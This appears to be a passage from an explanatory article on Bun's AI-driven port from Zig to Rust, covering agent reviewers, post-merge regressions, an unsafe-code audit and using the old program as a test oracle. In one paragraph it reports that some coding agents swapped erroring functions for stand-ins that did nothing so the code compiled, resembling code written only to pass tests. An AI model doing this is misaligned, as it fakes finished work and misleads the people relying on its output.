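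One group of failures shows that even a good test can depend on an accidental detail of the old program. A test gave Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected it to report an error instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Presumably, users only need Bun not to crash and don't mind if it reads the file, but someone has to recognize that before deciding whether to change the test or the program.

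#### The reviewing agents

Two Claude agents reviewed each change that another Claude agent had written. They worked in separate contexts, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. If they found problems, a fourth agent fixed them.

In one case, the new code called another library to close a connection to a separate process. The library would close it slightly later, but Rust would free the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled without errors, and a reviewer caught the bug by working out the order of events.

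Sumner doesn't estimate what share of the bugs the reviewers caught. They used the same model that wrote the code, so they may have missed some of the kinds of bugs it tends to introduce.

#### The engineer

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. During the port, Sumner mainly watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong.

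This mattered when the agents were trying to get the code to compile. Some replaced functions that had errors with stand-ins that did nothing, which removed the errors without doing the work, much like code written only to pass its tests. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner noticed that the reviewing agents needed a rule against this, and told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. They could apply that rule themselves, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

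Sumner reviewed the finished change by checking that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and Rust versions, and by comparing a lot of the code side by side. Sumner also ran some commands by hand before merging the change.

### Faults that surfaced after the merge

By July 8, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the Zig version but not in the Rust version, and the team had fixed them all. This is a small number for a program of that size, but it includes only known faults, and the team had not yet made a stable release of the Rust version. Nobody ported Bun by hand, so the number can't be compared with what human programmers would have missed.

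Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. This is a simplified example, with the Zig line first and the Rust line second:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index);
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the result. Zig always runs the call inside `assert`, but Rust runs `debug_assert!` only in debug builds, which developers use for testing, and leaves the whole line out of the version that users get. In that version, the file was never added to the list, so in some projects Bun no longer updated a web page correctly while a developer was editing its code. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily think the translation was exact.

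Another fault should have been easier to see. The Zig code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had used blocks of 64 in the Rust version, with a comment saying the value was temporary. It stayed in the merged code and cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. The tests evidently didn't use enough files to reach it.

The other two regressions that Sumner explains are smaller. Bun crashed on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, and one command printed a stray "r" after package names. In all four cases, the requirement was clear because the old version had behaved correctly. The new code failed on inputs or under conditions that the checks did not cover.

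The tests also couldn't show whether the port had achieved its purpose of reducing memory bugs, because the Zig version had passed them despite having such bugs. A week after the merge, Bun (2026) published an AI-generated audit that counted 13,365 blocks of code marked `unsafe`, a label for operations whose memory safety the Rust compiler can't guarantee. The audit estimated that about 9,300 could become ordinary safe code, while around 4,000 would have to stay `unsafe`, many because Bun relies on libraries written in C and C++.

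The audit also listed functions that were labeled safe but could cause memory errors. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a bug report about one such case. Code with no `unsafe` label could request a file path from Bun after the memory holding the path had been freed. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code to check for this kind of error, detected it.

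The team kept checking the code after merging it. By July, the team had completed 11 rounds of automated security review. It had also run Bun's parsers, which read files such as code and settings, about 100 billion times on generated inputs. This led to around 15 pull requests, which people reviewed.

When Sumner merged the port, he was not yet confident enough to release it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began using it on June 17, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on August 20, more than three months after the merge. That release also included many new features, so the delay can't be attributed to the port alone. Still, the 11 days cover only the time it took to write the code and get it through the tests.

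### Why a port is an easier case

Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs both a motivated engineer who knows the code well and tests so thorough that any program that passes them works. The 19 regressions suggest that even Bun's tests were not quite that thorough. But in a port, the old program can supply the expected result for almost any new test.

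If the shop's developers translate their shipping function into Rust, they can run both versions on thousands of orders and investigate any difference, without anyone working out the correct charge by hand. If both versions ship the 55-euro basket with the voucher for free, the translation is faithful for that order. The old program serves as a test oracle, like the reference patches TestJack used.

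Bun's developers did something similar for a later port. In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduced a new type checker, which looks for certain mistakes in TypeScript code before it runs. It is a port of Microsoft's checker and matched the expected results in all 51,210 official conformance checks. Sumner wrote that for such a complex program "conformance tests aren't enough", so the team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the two checkers' output. Both checkers had to report each error with the same error code and at the same place in the same file.

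Sumner mentions no comparison like this for the main port in May. Running both versions of Bun on many generated files might have exposed the crash on odd-length text, and comparing their printed output might have caught the stray "r". These tests would have been less likely to reveal the lower limit on file names unless they included very large projects.

Comparing a translation with the old program can't reveal mistakes copied from it, however. The agents copied at least one bug from the Zig code, an access just past the end of a list, and the smaller file-name blocks then exposed it. If the shop had always meant its shipping function to use the total after discounts, a faithful translation would still charge some customers the wrong amount.

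A new feature often has no earlier version to compare against. If the shop wants to add vouchers for the first time, its old program can help check that orders without vouchers still work, but somebody has to decide what an order with a voucher should cost. Bug fixes have a related problem, because the old program is wrong on the inputs that matter. Bun 1.4 fixed at least 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version, and matching the old behavior would have preserved them.

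Bun's agents now mostly do this kind of work. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical post by Piirainen, a longtime user, quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". In the month before the post, the project's bot made about 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes), and Sumner made 790. More than 5,000 pull requests were open.
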